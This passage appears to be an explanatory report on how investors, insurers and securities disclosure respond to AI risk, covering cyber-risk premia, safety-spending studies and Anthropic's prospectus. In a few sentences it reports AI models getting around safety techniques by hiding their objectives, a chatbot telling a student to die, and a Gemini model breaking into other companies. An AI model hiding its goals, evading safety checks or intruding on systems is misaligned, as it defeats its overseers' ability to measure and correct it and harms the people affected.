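If investors demanded a premium for holding companies that manage AI risk poorly, those companies' shares should have earned higher returns afterwards. Ceccarelli and Wang tested this on 211 AI-exposed companies. Their portfolio held the worst-rated fifth and bet against the best-rated fifth, so it made money when the worst-rated shares did better. From January 2023 to December 2024 it gained about 55%, while the same strategy among less exposed companies gained about 16%.

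After adjustment for standard influences on returns, such as company size, the AI-exposed portfolio gained 0.08% to 0.09% a day, or roughly 21% a year. The earlier fall of 5.2 points is too small to fit a risk premium that large. If investors had begun to require an extra 21 points a year for even two years, the shares would first have had to fall about 30%.

The absence of a disaster can't explain much of the gain either. If the shares fell 5.2% because investors feared accidents, and two years without one removed that fear completely, the price would recover by about 5%, not 55%. Most of the gain probably came from other good news at companies that happened to have poor ratings, or from chance.

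The true premium could be much smaller, because the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 2% to 40% a year, and 2% would be believable. Ceccarelli and Wang emphasize the contrast between the two portfolios more than the size of the gain. But the difference between the adjusted returns is only about 1.8 standard errors if the two estimates are independent.

Shares that are prone to crash don't normally earn higher returns. Yang (2023), in *Essays in Asset Pricing and Investor Behavior*, used data from 1996 onwards to estimate each US company's chance of losing more than about a fifth of its value in a month. A one-standard-deviation increase in that chance was associated with monthly returns about 0.5 percentage points lower, after adjusting for other risks. Small investors on the trading app Robinhood bought too many of these shares, while large institutions tended to sell them. Investors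 overall therefore seem to underprice the risk of a crash at an individual company, at least when they are optimistic.

If the same were true of AI risk, poorly managed AI users should have earned low returns in the long run. Their high returns in 2023 and 2024 are only weak evidence against that, because the large losses may not have happened yet, just as an insurer that undercharges for earthquake cover looks profitable until there is an earthquake.

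### The premium for cyber risk

Cyber risk has a longer record, including many actual attacks. Florackis, Louca and colleagues (2023), in *Cybersecurity Risk*, compared the risk warnings in companies' annual reports with those of companies that hackers had recently attacked. Companies with more similar wording scored higher. A one-unit increase in the standardised score raised the probability of a future attack by 93%.

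Companies with high cyber-risk scores outperformed those with low scores by about 8% a year between 2007 and 2018. The high-scoring companies did badly on days when Google searches about cybersecurity rose, as one would expect if their higher returns compensate investors for bearing cyber risk. *The Cyber Risk Premium*, which predicts attacks from company characteristics, also finds higher returns at riskier companies. When those companies did badly, funds that invest in cybersecurity firms did well.

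Evidence from options supports the same conclusion. *Cyber Risk* (Jamilov, Rey and Tahoun, 2023) measured how much cyber risk came up on the earnings calls of 13,000 companies in 85 countries, and found that investors paid more for options that protect against losses at the more exposed companies.

The size of the premium is less certain. *Cyber risk and the cross-section of stock returns* (Celeny and Maréchal, 2024) scored whole annual reports by their similarity to technical descriptions of attacks and estimated a premium of 6.93% a year up to 2022. Its portfolio earned 11.88% a year before November 2020, when the first paper on the premium appeared. The two averages imply that the portfolio then lost roughly 20% a year until the end of 2022. Technology shares fell heavily in 2022, so the portfolio may partly be a bet on companies that depend on technology, even though the estimates control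 for many company characteristics.

A premium of 7% or 8% is also hard to reconcile with the cost of breaches. A company certain to suffer one breach of its customers' financial data every year would lose about 1% of its value a year. If the premium is real, investors are either demanding far too much compensation or pricing in the risk of an attack much worse than those in the breach studies, and in either case they are not underpricing cyber risk.

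Some evidence conflicts with the premium. In a study by Liu, Marsh and Xiao, the shares most sensitive to cybercrime news earned lower returns, but Celeny and Maréchal, who cite the study, argue that it captured actual attacks rather than underlying risk. Evidence from the 2020 attack on SolarWinds, a software supplier whose product gave hackers a way into its customers' systems, is also mixed. Florackis and colleagues found that companies with high cyber risk scores lost value when the news broke, but Maréchal and Monnet (2026), in *Disentangling the sources of cyber risk premia*, could draw no conclusion from the event using their own scores.

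Maréchal and Monnet also divided cyber risk into four types of attack and found that investors didn't distinguish between them. This matters for AI because a company can reduce one danger without reducing the others. If investors treat all cyber risks alike, a bank that makes its chatbot much harder to trick may see little benefit in its share price.

### Insurers that exclude AI losses

Insurers must price a risk before any accident happens, or refuse to cover it. Many can now exclude AI risk with a standard clause. Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* reports that insurers asked for tools to deal with the risk, and that Verisk, whose policy wording much of the industry uses, wrote optional exclusions that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising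 injury arising out of generative AI, according to Policyholder Pulse, an insurance law blog.

The insurer Berkley has gone further with what it calls an absolute AI exclusion. Jones Day (2026), a law firm that advises policyholders, notes that other policies may still pay for some AI losses. For example, a cyber or property policy might cover a business whose supplies stop because a logistics platform fails. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over the scope of the new exclusions.

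Rosanes (2026), in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force by August 2026. That is a small number in a country with millions of businesses, but no admitted insurance product (one from an insurer that a state licenses and supervises) replaced the lost cover. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to help insurers price AI risk, says in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026) that most companies haven't bought AI-specific policies and that insurers are removing AI cover faster than they add it.

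An insurer may refuse a risk because it can't estimate the losses or because they would all arrive together, so a refusal to cover AI doesn't show that insurers expect larger AI losses than shareholders do. Suppose 10,000 customers each have a 1% chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer pays about $100 million a year, and between $80 million and $120 million in 19 years out of 20. If all the customers use the same AI model and it fails everywhere at once, the insurer pays $10 billion in one year out of 100 and nothing in the others.

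The average cost is the same, but only a very large insurer could survive the second case. A shareholder in one of the customers loses only a share of $1 million and may barely notice. The insurer's refusal and a steady share price can therefore both be reasonable responses to the same risk. Insurers have had similar worries about cyberattacks. Celeny and Maréchal quote Mario Greco, chief executive of Zurich Insurance, who predicted that cyberattacks would become "uninsurable" and called for governments to share the largest losses.

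When an insurer excludes AI claims, a rich company has to pay them itself, which gives it a stronger reason to prevent accidents. A company with few assets gains less of this incentive, as Shavell showed, and its victims may go unpaid. Exclusions could therefore increase the external cost of AI accidents at the companies least able to pay for them.

Insurers may start charging for the risk instead of excluding it. The law firm Fenwick compares the AI exclusions to cyber insurance, where insurers first removed cyber losses from general policies and then sold separate cover. A lawyer quoted in Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) expects some insurers to take on AI risks for an additional premium. If those insurers inspected safeguards and charged careful companies less, managers could count the savings as a return on safety spending,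 even if the share price didn't move.

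## Studies of whether capital-market pressure changes safety spending

Share prices and insurance premiums make companies safer only if managers respond to them. That response is hard to observe because companies generally don't track what they spend on safety, according to Cohn and Wardlaw's *Financing Constraints and Workplace Safety* (2016). The spending is spread across many small things, such as training, stronger cable and leaving machines idle until they are repaired. Most researchers therefore look for the results of spending too little, including injuries, safety violations and product recalls.

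### Companies that just meet their profit forecasts

A company's shares can fall sharply overnight if its profit misses analysts' forecast. EBay's shares fell 22% after its profit for the last quarter of 2004 came in one cent a share below their forecast, although investors may also have disliked other parts of the report.

Caskey and Ozel (2017), in *Earnings expectations and employee safety*, tested whether companies compromise worker safety to meet earnings forecasts. They combined companies' financial results with injury records from the US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA). In *Earnings Expectations and Employee Safety May Not Mix* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2017), they reported that the injury rate was about 12% higher at companies that met or just beat the forecast than at other companies.

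The comparison group contains both companies that missed their forecast and companies that beat it comfortably. Injuries would be most common among the companies that missed if poor business alone caused them, and among those that beat it comfortably if rapid growth alone did. A peak in the middle would be expected if managers near the target cut corners to reach it.

Many companies near the target would have reached it without cutting corners on safety, so the effect at those that did may be much larger. If only a quarter of these companies cut corners, their injury rate would have to be 48% higher to raise the group's average by 12%.

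Caskey and Ozel found that, among companies that just reached their profit forecasts, injuries were higher where output per worker was higher and where the company had cut discretionary spending, which includes training and supervision. Heavier workloads and spending cuts are therefore two likely ways that pressure to meet forecasts leads to injuries. But the evidence is observational. A late rush of orders could lift profits above the forecast and also tire workers, without any manager having traded safety for profit.

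The link was weaker in states where injuries cost employers more in workers' compensation, in highly unionised industries, and at companies with many government contracts, which a poor safety record can put at risk. This fits the idea that managers cut back less on safety when the company pays more of the cost of an accident.

### Chief executives who are about to sell shares

In Stein's model, managers cut worthwhile investments because they will soon sell some of their shares. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen (2016) tested this in *Equity Vesting and Investment*, using the dates when chief executives' shares and options vest, which is when the executives become free to sell or exercise them. Boards usually fix these dates several years ahead, so a sudden change in the company's prospects is unlikely to explain why a large amount vests in one quarter and nothing in the next.

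The sample has 26,724 quarterly observations of US companies and their chief executives between 2006 and 2010. When the value of vesting equity was one standard deviation higher, executives sold $140,000 more equity that quarter, and growth in research and capital spending was lower by an annualised 0.2% of the company's assets. That is 11% of the average investment rate, or about $1.8 million a year for the median company, which has assets of $856 million.

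The executives had a fairly small motive. Equity vested in 38% of quarters, averaging about $2.1 million in those quarters. An executive who sold all of it would gain $21,000 if the share price were 1% higher. The same executives held an average of $5.7 million in unvested equity, which would lose value if the cut later hurt the company.

The cut may also have been sensible, if these executives had been investing too much and the approaching sale made them more careful. Edmans and colleagues looked for signs of a wider efficiency drive and found no change in operating costs relative to sales. Boards might also have scheduled vesting for quarters when they expected few good projects, but the result held for grants made at least two years earlier, when such a forecast would have been difficult. In a later article, *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, Edmans (2019) still considers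 it a central problem that, even if pay causes a cut, it is hard to show that the cut destroys long-term value.

The study measures spending on research, buildings and equipment, which leaves out much safety work. Training and maintenance, for example, are operating costs. Those costs didn't fall relative to sales, but safety may be too small a part of them for a cut to show. At an AI developer, though, months of model testing could well count as research.

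In a 2005 survey by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal, which Edmans and colleagues cite, 80% of executives said they would cut discretionary spending on research, advertising and maintenance to meet a profit target. Maintenance is the closest of the three to safety, but the survey recorded only what executives said they would do.

### Companies short of cash

Debt can also reduce safety spending. A company with large interest payments may not have the cash for a safeguard that would pay for itself in three years. This can happen even if its managers care only about the long term, unlike the managers in Stein's model.

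Cohn and Wardlaw compared company debt with injury records from 25,380 US workplaces belonging to 2,251 listed companies between 2002 and 2009. When a company's ratio of debt to assets was one standard deviation (22 percentage points) higher, its workplaces had 5.6% more injuries the following year. The average workplace had about 4.1 injuries per 100 employees a year, so this is about one extra injury a year for every 430 employees.

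The estimate compares each workplace with itself in other years, so lasting differences in danger between workplaces can't explain it. Higher debt came before the injuries, and debt in later years was unrelated to them, which makes it less likely that accidents led companies to borrow. However, bad management could raise debt first and injuries later, and Cohn and Wardlaw say this result alone isn't strong evidence of causation.

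Cohn and Wardlaw therefore studied three events that changed some companies' cash for reasons unrelated to safety, comparing affected workplaces with similar unaffected ones each time. A tax holiday in 2004 let companies bring foreign profits home at a rate of 5.25% instead of 35%. The credit crisis of 2007 and 2008 hurt companies that happened to have a lot of debt falling due. Rising oil prices gave oil companies more cash to spend on their other businesses, such as chemical plants.

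| Event | Effect on cash | Change in injury rate relative to similar workplaces | Implied effect of a one-standard-deviation change in cash flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax holiday | More | −2.4% | −8.7% |
| Credit crisis | Less | +2.8% | +11.9% |
| Doubling of the oil price | More | −2.2% | −8.4% |

The paper's headline figures, in the last column, correspond to a swing in yearly cash flow worth almost 15% of a company's assets. The actual changes in companies' cash flow were much smaller, and so were the changes in injuries.

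Each test has weaknesses. The oil test covers only 150 workplaces owned by 19 companies. In the credit crisis test, injury rates at the two groups of workplaces were already following different trends before the crisis. When Cohn and Wardlaw matched workplaces within the same industry, the tax holiday result was no longer statistically significant in the main type of regression, though it remained significant in a second type designed for counts of injuries. Still, the three events affected largely different companies, so a single flaw is unlikely to have pushed all three results in the same direction.

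Injuries also seem to reduce shareholder value. A one-standard-deviation rise in a company's injury rate was associated with a fall in Tobin's Q of about 0.06 the next year, equivalent to 6% of the book value of its assets. Cohn and Wardlaw estimate that each injury costs the company roughly $100,000, mostly through higher wages for dangerous work and lost productivity. If that is right, companies with little cash let injuries rise even though the injuries lowered their market value, so a share price that correctly reflected every accident would not have been enough to stop them.

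Research on lenders and product safety supports the same conclusion. *Creditor Control Rights and Workplace Safety* (2023) finds that workplaces became less safe after companies broke the terms of their loans and creditors gained more control over them. *Impact of Financial Leverage on the Incidence and Severity of Product Failures* (Kini, Shenoy and Subramaniam, 2017) finds that companies with more debt or a higher risk of bankruptcy had more frequent and more severe recalls. The study uses two shocks that reduced cash flow across whole industries. It also finds more recalls at companies that had a lot of debt due when the financial crisis began.

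Recalls are an imperfect measure of safety because they happen only when someone finds a defect and the company acts on it. A company short of cash has a reason to delay a recall, which would hide part of the effect. Regulators might also watch financially troubled companies more closely, which would exaggerate it.

*Debt enforcement, financial leverage, and product failures*, which uses evidence from China and the United States, finds fewer product failures at indebted companies where lenders have little power to collect. These companies risk less by defaulting and tend to invest more. This suggests that lenders' ability to demand payment, rather than debt itself, makes products less safe.

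Safety can also worsen when business is good. *Demand Conditions and Worker Safety* (Charles, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) studied US metal mines, whose income depends on world prices that no single mine controls. When metal prices rose, injuries and safety violations increased substantially. Higher prices mean that a mine gives up more revenue for each hour it spends on safety checks instead of digging ore. But shocks that gave mines more cash without making production more valuable reduced injuries, as Cohn and Wardlaw's results would predict.

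### Listed and private owners

The studies of debt don't isolate the effect of the stock market, since private companies borrow too. A more direct test compares the same workplace under private and listed owners.

Gilje and Wittry (2021), in *Is Public Equity Deadly?*, compared safety under listed and unlisted ownership at 4,257 US coal mines. The mines had 1,411 owners, of which 68 were listed at some point. When a mine came under listed ownership, because a listed company bought it or its owner went public, violations that inspectors thought unlikely to cause an accident rose by nearly 57%. The most dangerous kind of violation didn't increase. Deaths rose by an amount equal to four times the sample average, but fatal accidents are rare, so a few of them could strongly affect that figure.

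Output per hour worked rose by 13.2%, which Gilje and Wittry estimate would add $3.19 million a year to the average mine's profit if wages and hours stayed the same. If a fatal accident cost the owner $10 million, its annual probability would have to rise by 32 percentage points to cancel out that gain. The violations increased mainly at the mines with the largest productivity gains. Listed owners thus seem to have accepted more tail risk, the risk of rare and very large losses, in return for profit they could report every quarter.

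Inspectors may have looked harder at mines with well-known owners, but then they would probably have found more violations of every kind. A more serious concern is that listed companies may choose to buy mines where they see room to raise output. Gilje and Wittry found no change in safety or productivity in the years before a mine changed owners, which rules out an existing trend. But an ambitious private buyer might have run the mine the same way.

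Two other results make the stock market a more likely cause. The whole effect came in years of falling coal prices, when shareholders find it hardest to tell bad luck from bad management and managers have the most reason to fear for their jobs. And when the regulator moved an inspection office further away, violations and productivity rose at mines with listed owners but not at those with private ones. However, part of the difference may come from private owners' local ties, since those who live near the mine may care about their workers for reasons unrelated to profit. The effect appeared only at mines near the owner's headquarters, which fits this explanation.

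The falling-price result is compatible with the finding that injuries at metal mines rose in booms. Charles and colleagues measured how prices affect injuries at all mines, while Gilje and Wittry measured the gap between listed and private owners. That gap could widen in a slump even if injuries rise everywhere in a boom.

By contrast, *Private Equity Buyouts and Workplace Safety* (Cohn, Nestoriak and Wardlaw, 2020) found a large and lasting fall in injury rates after private equity firms bought listed US companies and took them private. Terry College of Business' *Study finds private equity buyouts create safer workplaces* puts the fall at 11% to 15%. Buyouts usually add a lot of debt, which should have made workplaces more dangerous, so something else must have outweighed the effect of the debt.

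In a 2018 draft, Cohn and colleagues linked the fall in injuries after private equity buyouts of listed companies to relief from the market's focus on short-term results. They found no such fall when the company was already private, which fits that explanation. But private equity firms may look for badly run listed companies that they can improve, and better management may also make factories safer. The new owners also had a financial reason to reduce injuries, since companies with larger falls were more likely to return to the stock market later.

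### What companies do after a breach

Companies often spend more on security after a breach. Bana, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2022), in *Human Capital Acquisition in Response to Data Breaches*, compared job advertisements by breached companies with those of other companies before and after the breach. Breached companies advertised for more cybersecurity staff, but also more lawyers and public relations staff, who can limit the damage from a breach without making another one less likely.

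The response was modest. The chance that a breached company advertised a cybersecurity job rose by about two percentage points, and the extra hiring of all three kinds came to about $62,000 a year in wages for the average company. That is more than a third of the median cost of a cyber incident in Romanosky's figures, but a tiny fraction of the $495 million in market value that the attacked companies in Kamiya and colleagues' study typically lost. Hiring is only part of the response. Target, for example, also spent $100 million on new systems.

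Bana and colleagues also found that companies under greater public scrutiny were more likely to hire security staff, while scrutiny had less effect on whether they hired lawyers and publicists. They conclude that public attention can bring a company's incentives closer to the public's. But the most heavily covered breaches were probably also among the worst, and a company has more to repair after a bad breach even without press coverage.

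Companies also buy more kinds of protection. Hajizada, Etgar Itzhaki and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Ransomware Attacks on Security Portfolios*, matched 102 US organisations that disclosed ransomware attacks in 2019 or 2020 with 102 others of similar size in the same industry. In a ransomware attack, criminals lock computer systems and demand payment to release them. The researchers counted how many of five basic security functions, such as detecting attacks and recovering from them, each organisation's products covered.

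| | 2018 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked organisations | 1.54 | 2.42 |
| Similar organisations | 1.51 | 1.93 |

The attacked organisations gained about half a function more than the others, a statistically significant difference. Their total number of security products also grew by about 1.5 more, but that difference could be due to chance. Even after an attack, the average victim covered fewer than half of the five functions.

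Neither study shows that the share price prompted the spending. An organisation whose computers stop working for a week learns about its weaknesses directly, and would have reason to fix them even without shareholders. To isolate the market's role, researchers would need to compare companies with equally damaging breaches but different share price reactions, to see whether those whose shares fell further spent more afterwards.

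Pay changes like those Tosun found, and resignations like that of Cruise's chief executive, give other executives a reason to prevent accidents, but could also give them a reason to conceal them.

### What is known about AI companies

None of these studies measures safety work at AI companies, and there seems to be no causal study of whether investors have led an AI company to release a model sooner or test it less. The evidence is mainly testimony. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on how to control very capable AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". A month later, current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said in an open letter that AI companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight.

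These people had seen the companies' work from the inside, which outside researchers rarely get to do. But employees who leave in protest are not a random sample of staff, and their statements don't show how many days of testing a company cut or what it would have done without investors. OpenAI had no public share price in 2024, so any pressure on it came from some mixture of private investors, rival developers and its own leaders' ambitions. An employee who sees a rushed launch can't easily tell which of these caused it.

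Companies' statements that their customers demand safe products are also testimony, and they have an obvious reason to make them. Tsoy's model shows how such demand could lead businesses to pay for safety training, but it doesn't test whether they do.

Research on other industries suggests that AI developers might cut safety work either because delays lose sales or because cash is short. A developer that easily raises billions of dollars has more in common with a metal mine in a boom than with Cohn and Wardlaw's indebted factories. Each week of testing delays sales of a product that customers will pay a lot for, so testing means losing more revenue when demand is high. If investors became less willing to fund AI, that loss might shrink, but developers could run short of cash for safety work. Easier or tighter funding could therefore make developers more or less safe, depending on which effect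 is larger.

Listed companies that adopt AI may more closely resemble the companies Caskey and Ozel studied. A bank that is about to miss its profit forecast can postpone the security review of its chatbot without any outsider noticing. Researchers could look for this effect only with a record of AI failures as complete as the injury logs that many US employers must legally keep, and the AI incident databases are far less complete.

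A researcher could apply the method of Edmans and colleagues to developers by checking whether listed companies test new models for less time when their executives' shares are about to vest. Testing times vary for many other reasons, and there are few major releases to study. If testing times have a standard deviation of 20 days, and half of 40 releases fall in quarters with a lot of vesting, the difference in average testing time between the two groups would have to exceed 12 days to be statistically significant.

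Anthropic's planned share listing would allow a before-and-after comparison like Gilje and Wittry's, but with one company instead of thousands of mines. The company's models, competitors and regulations would all change over the same period, so even a sharp fall in testing time after the listing would be hard to attribute to shareholder pressure.

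## What companies tell investors about AI risk, and what the law requires

A listed US company can cut its testing without telling anyone, but it must tell investors about its material risks once a year. A risk is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important when deciding whether to buy, sell or hold the shares. Companies describe these risks in the "Risk Factors" section of Form 10-K, the annual report they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock market regulator. If investors underprice AI risk because they know too little about it, these filings should contain some of the information they lack.

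### How many companies warn about AI

Most large US companies now warn investors about AI. The Conference Board's *In the S&P 500, Disclosure of AI Risks Surges* reports that 12% of S&P 500 companies disclosed AI as a risk in 2023 and 83% did in 2025. In October 2025, Fortune (2025) reported an earlier count of 72% for that year.

Far more companies mention AI as a risk in their annual reports than in 2020, but smaller companies do so less often. *Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 30,000 annual reports by over 7,000 US companies. The share that mentioned AI as a risk rose from 4% for 2020 to 43% for 2024. In Britain, *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) found mentions of AI risk in 2.8% of listed companies' annual reports in 2020 and 41.2% in 2025. On AIM, London's market for smaller companies, the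 2025 figure was 6.4%.

These counts don't measure how dangerous a company's own AI is. About 26% of the US companies listed AI as a risk but didn't mention it in the description of their business. Many warnings concern other people's AI or new laws. Baker Hughes, an energy technology company, warned that hackers would use AI, and a Blackstone infrastructure fund warned that the European Union's AI Act could add to its costs.

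Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues closely read the filings of 50 companies and found an average of 11 sentences on legal risks, eight on competition, and only five on wider dangers such as cyberattacks, bias and unreliable systems. Some companies warned that they might adopt AI too slowly, which gives investors a reason to want faster, not more careful, deployment.

Few of the warnings are detailed. Jaworski and Sutton had a language model grade each British passage. A sentence saying that AI "may impact our business" counted as boilerplate, and a passage that named an area of risk, such as regulation, counted as moderate. A substantive passage had to explain how the harm could arise and give concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. Only 10.4% of the reports that mentioned AI risk in 2025 were graded substantive, or 4.3% of all reports.

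The 4.3% figure probably understates how many reports contain some useful detail, because each report received the grade that most of its passages had. A report with one substantive passage and two moderate ones, for example, counted as moderate. Even so, few companies seem to give detailed warnings routinely.

It can be sensible for a company to be vague. A precise account of a weakness could help a hacker or a plaintiff, while a broad warning has almost no downside. US law also makes it harder for investors to sue over a forecast that turns out wrong if the company published meaningful warnings with it.

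### Whether the warnings anticipate incidents

A warning is informative if companies that give it are more likely to have that kind of trouble later. Florackis and colleagues found that the wording of cybersecurity risk factors helped predict attacks. But *Whose Risks Count?* cites research in which the link weakened after the SEC issued guidance in 2011, because companies began to warn about cyber risk whether or not they were especially exposed. Now that 83% of the largest companies warn about AI, investors can't learn much from a bare mention of it either.

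Some evidence suggests that companies' statements about their AI use are informative. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *What Firms Disclose About Their Use of AI* (2024), companies that made such statements went on to have faster growth in sales and employment, and more volatile share prices.

*Whose Risks Count?* sorts AI incidents and the AI risk factors in company filings into the same 24 types of risk, then checks whether a company involved in each incident had already disclosed that type. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, a type of risk that Alphabet's filings already covered. The same month, changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60% to 80%. Alphabet hadn't disclosed that type of risk and didn't add it to its next filing.

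In 45% of the 1,901 incidents, a company involved had disclosed the type of risk beforehand. In 50%, no company involved had disclosed it before the incident or in its next regular filing. The study calculated how often disclosures would match incidents by chance by shuffling the risk types among each company's incidents in the same year.

| Type of harm | Disclosed before the incident | Expected by chance |
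|---|---|---|
| System failures, such as errors and security flaws | 62% | 54% |
| Social harms, such as disinformation and concentration of power | 1% | 29% |

In their filings, companies therefore anticipated system failures only slightly better than chance, given how many kinds of risk each company listed. They left out social harms far more consistently than chance would explain. This is consistent with companies disclosing harms that could cost their shareholders money, but the study didn't measure those costs, and some of the omitted harms may also have been expensive for the companies.

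The share of system failures that companies never disclosed fell from 61% in 2016–2019 to 19% in 2024–2026. But investors in AI adopters get less warning than investors in AI developers. Companies had disclosed the relevant risk before 58% of incidents in which they only provided the system, compared with 24% of incidents in which they only used it.

*Whose Risks Count?* also cites a study by Jiang and colleagues, in which share prices reacted less to AI incidents if the company had disclosed the risk. This may be because investors had already lowered the price, or because companies mostly warn about common failures that cost them little.

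Companies warn about AI risk much more often than they report actual harm. *The AI incident disclosure shadow* (Chincholikar and Chawla, 2026) examined what 21 US companies filed in the 12 months after 307 AI incidents. The companies specifically disclosed four of the incidents and mentioned the legal consequences of three more. Their filings included general language about AI risk after 278 incidents, but it matched both the technology and the harm in only 84. In Britain, Jaworski and Sutton found that only four of 9,821 reports described harm that AI had caused.

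Most of the incidents disclosed in US filings had affected a company's accounts or led to formal legal action. Zillow, a property website, reported a cost of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, which was about 1.2% of General Motors' market value. An accident would have to cost Alphabet roughly $49 billion to equal the same share of its market value.

More severe incidents may be more likely to appear in filings, but the sample is too small to tell. Companies disclosed something substantive about two of the 42 most severe incidents and five of the other 265.

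In *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure*, Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues (2025) collected 7,856 AI-related filings on Form 8-K, which companies use to report important events between their regular reports. Of the filings a language model could read, it rated two thirds as positive and 18% as negative. Form 8-K also covers new contracts and financial results, so the positive tone isn't strong evidence that companies hide AI failures. A comparison with filings that don't mention AI would show whether the tone is unusual.

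### Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic's warnings to investors are much longer and blunter. Its prospectus, which a company must publish before selling shares to the public, became public on October 26, 2026. The risk factors run to 69,800 words, about 30% of the document, according to Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*. They fill about 94 pages, whereas Fortune 500 annual reports averaged 13 pages on risk in an analysis that Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues cite.

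Anthropic's prospectus says advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" without appropriate safeguards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, describes the prospectus's more specific warnings. Anthropic's models write much of its code and do a growing share of its safety research, so a misaligned model could undermine that work. The models have also become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, which could make their alignment harder to measure. The insurance industry as a whole might be unable to cover the losses from a catastrophe.

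Some of the warnings in Anthropic's prospectus describe things that have already happened, whereas most companies' filings present such problems as possibilities. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes a statement that people have circumvented the company's safeguards and may do so again. The prospectus also says that Anthropic's most capable models have shown abilities that could help people build chemical or biological weapons.

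The length of the prospectus is a poor measure of the danger, because companies have a legal incentive to list every risk. Investors who buy shares in a public offering can sue if the prospectus omits a material fact it should have included, and they don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Speaking openly about risk can also create legal problems, and Anthropic warns that opponents may use its public statements about AI risk against it in court.

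### Why the first-day rise doesn't show that investors ignored the warnings

Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, 2026. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that they closed at just over $97, above the $83 offer price, on a day when major US share indexes fell to seven-month lows. The rise alone does not show that investors had read about the risk of human extinction and decided to buy anyway.

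But the first-day rise doesn't measure how investors reacted to the warnings, which had been public for 24 days. Investors could already have allowed for the risks when they told the banks what they would pay, so any discount would have been in the $83 offer price. The rise shows only that the banks and the company set that price below what investors would pay on the first day, which is normal. Since 1980, shares in new US listings have risen almost 20% on average on their first day.

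The closing price doesn't show the size of any discount either. Suppose investors thought the shares would be worth $121 without the risk of an accident that ruined the company, and they put the chance of such an accident at 20%. They would pay about $97. Investors who saw no such risk and thought the shares were worth $97 would pay the same.

Researchers also can't run an ordinary event study on the publication of the prospectus, because Anthropic had no public share price at the time. They could look at listed companies that own part of Anthropic, but the prospectus also revealed its revenue and losses, so any change in those companies' share prices could reflect that news rather than the risk warnings. Many of the warnings were also already public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had previously put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%.

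Investors who believed the most extreme warning, that AI could kill everyone, might still not pay less for the shares. Every investment would then be worthless, including cash, so this danger is no reason to buy another company's shares instead. Refusing to buy also does almost nothing to reduce the danger. Smaller catastrophes, such as one that bankrupted Anthropic but left other companies unharmed, should lower the price, but shareholders would still lose no more than they had invested.

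### Costs to shareholders and costs to everyone else

Bhaskar Chakravorti, dean of global business at Tufts University's Fletcher School, argues that Anthropic's prospectus leaves out the harm the company's products could do to everyone else. The prospectus covers lost jobs, rogue AI agents and concentrated power, but only as things that might cost Anthropic money.

Chakravorti's evidence is a register of 103 AI risks that he compiled with the charity Oxfam. Its examples include a person in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged, a Polish doctor whose skills declined through reliance on an algorithm, and a Kenyan worker who had the traumatic job of labelling toxic content. The prospectus mentions overreliance on AI once and never mentions the loss of human skills.

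Some of these examples involve other organisations' systems, so they are weak evidence against Anthropic, and a prospectus can reasonably leave them out. But the main objection doesn't depend on them, because Anthropic could describe every risk to its shareholders and still omit harm it will never pay for. *Whose Risks Count?* found the same omission across hundreds of companies.

Chakravorti also argues that shareholders will eventually bear some of these costs, through compensation or because customers find that AI saves them less than expected. If so, the costs may already be material, in which case existing law would require Anthropic to disclose them. Harm that never affects shareholders would need a different kind of document, such as the "Public Risk Statement" he proposes.

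### What US securities law requires

The Supreme Court adopted the reasonable-investor test of materiality in 1976. In 1988 it added that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on both its probability and its size. A 1% chance of a $1 billion loss has an expected cost of $10 million, which is 1% of the value of a $1 billion company but only 0.00025% of the value of a $4 trillion one.

No fixed percentage determines whether a loss is material. Under SEC staff guidance, even a small amount can be material for other reasons, such as when it hides an unlawful transaction. Companies therefore have considerable discretion, and a very large company can often conclude that a single AI failure is too small to report.

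In 2024 the Supreme Court ruled that private investors can't sue under the main anti-fraud rule merely because a company said nothing. They can sue over a statement that misleads because of what it omits. The SEC can still punish a company for leaving required information out of its filings.

A company can tell a half-truth by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook, now called Meta, agreed to pay $100 million in 2019 after the SEC accused it of describing the misuse of its users' data this way. *Whose Risks Count?* notes that Meta later added AI agents to its risk factors without acknowledging that the risk had materialised, but it does not claim that this broke the law.

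The SEC adopted separate rules for cybersecurity in 2023. Companies must explain in every annual report how they manage cyber risk and who oversees that work. They must also report a cyber incident on Form 8-K within four business days of deciding that it is material. The company makes that decision itself, but must do so without unreasonable delay.

These cyber rules cover only some AI failures. A bank would have to report a material leak if its AI assistant exposed customers' files, but the rules wouldn't apply if the assistant gave customers ruinous advice. The rules also concern harm to a company's own systems and data, so when Google's Gemini model broke into three other companies, they might have required a report from a listed victim, but not from Google.

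These reporting duties apply only to companies that have sold shares to the public or grown large enough that they must register with the SEC. Of the 9,001 incidents that *Whose Risks Count?* collected, 6,771 involved no company that files reports with the SEC. OpenAI, which plans to list in 2027, was linked to more incidents than any listed company except Alphabet. Anthropic's listing therefore gives investors regular reports from a developer that previously had no duty to publish them.

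### Liability for AI washing

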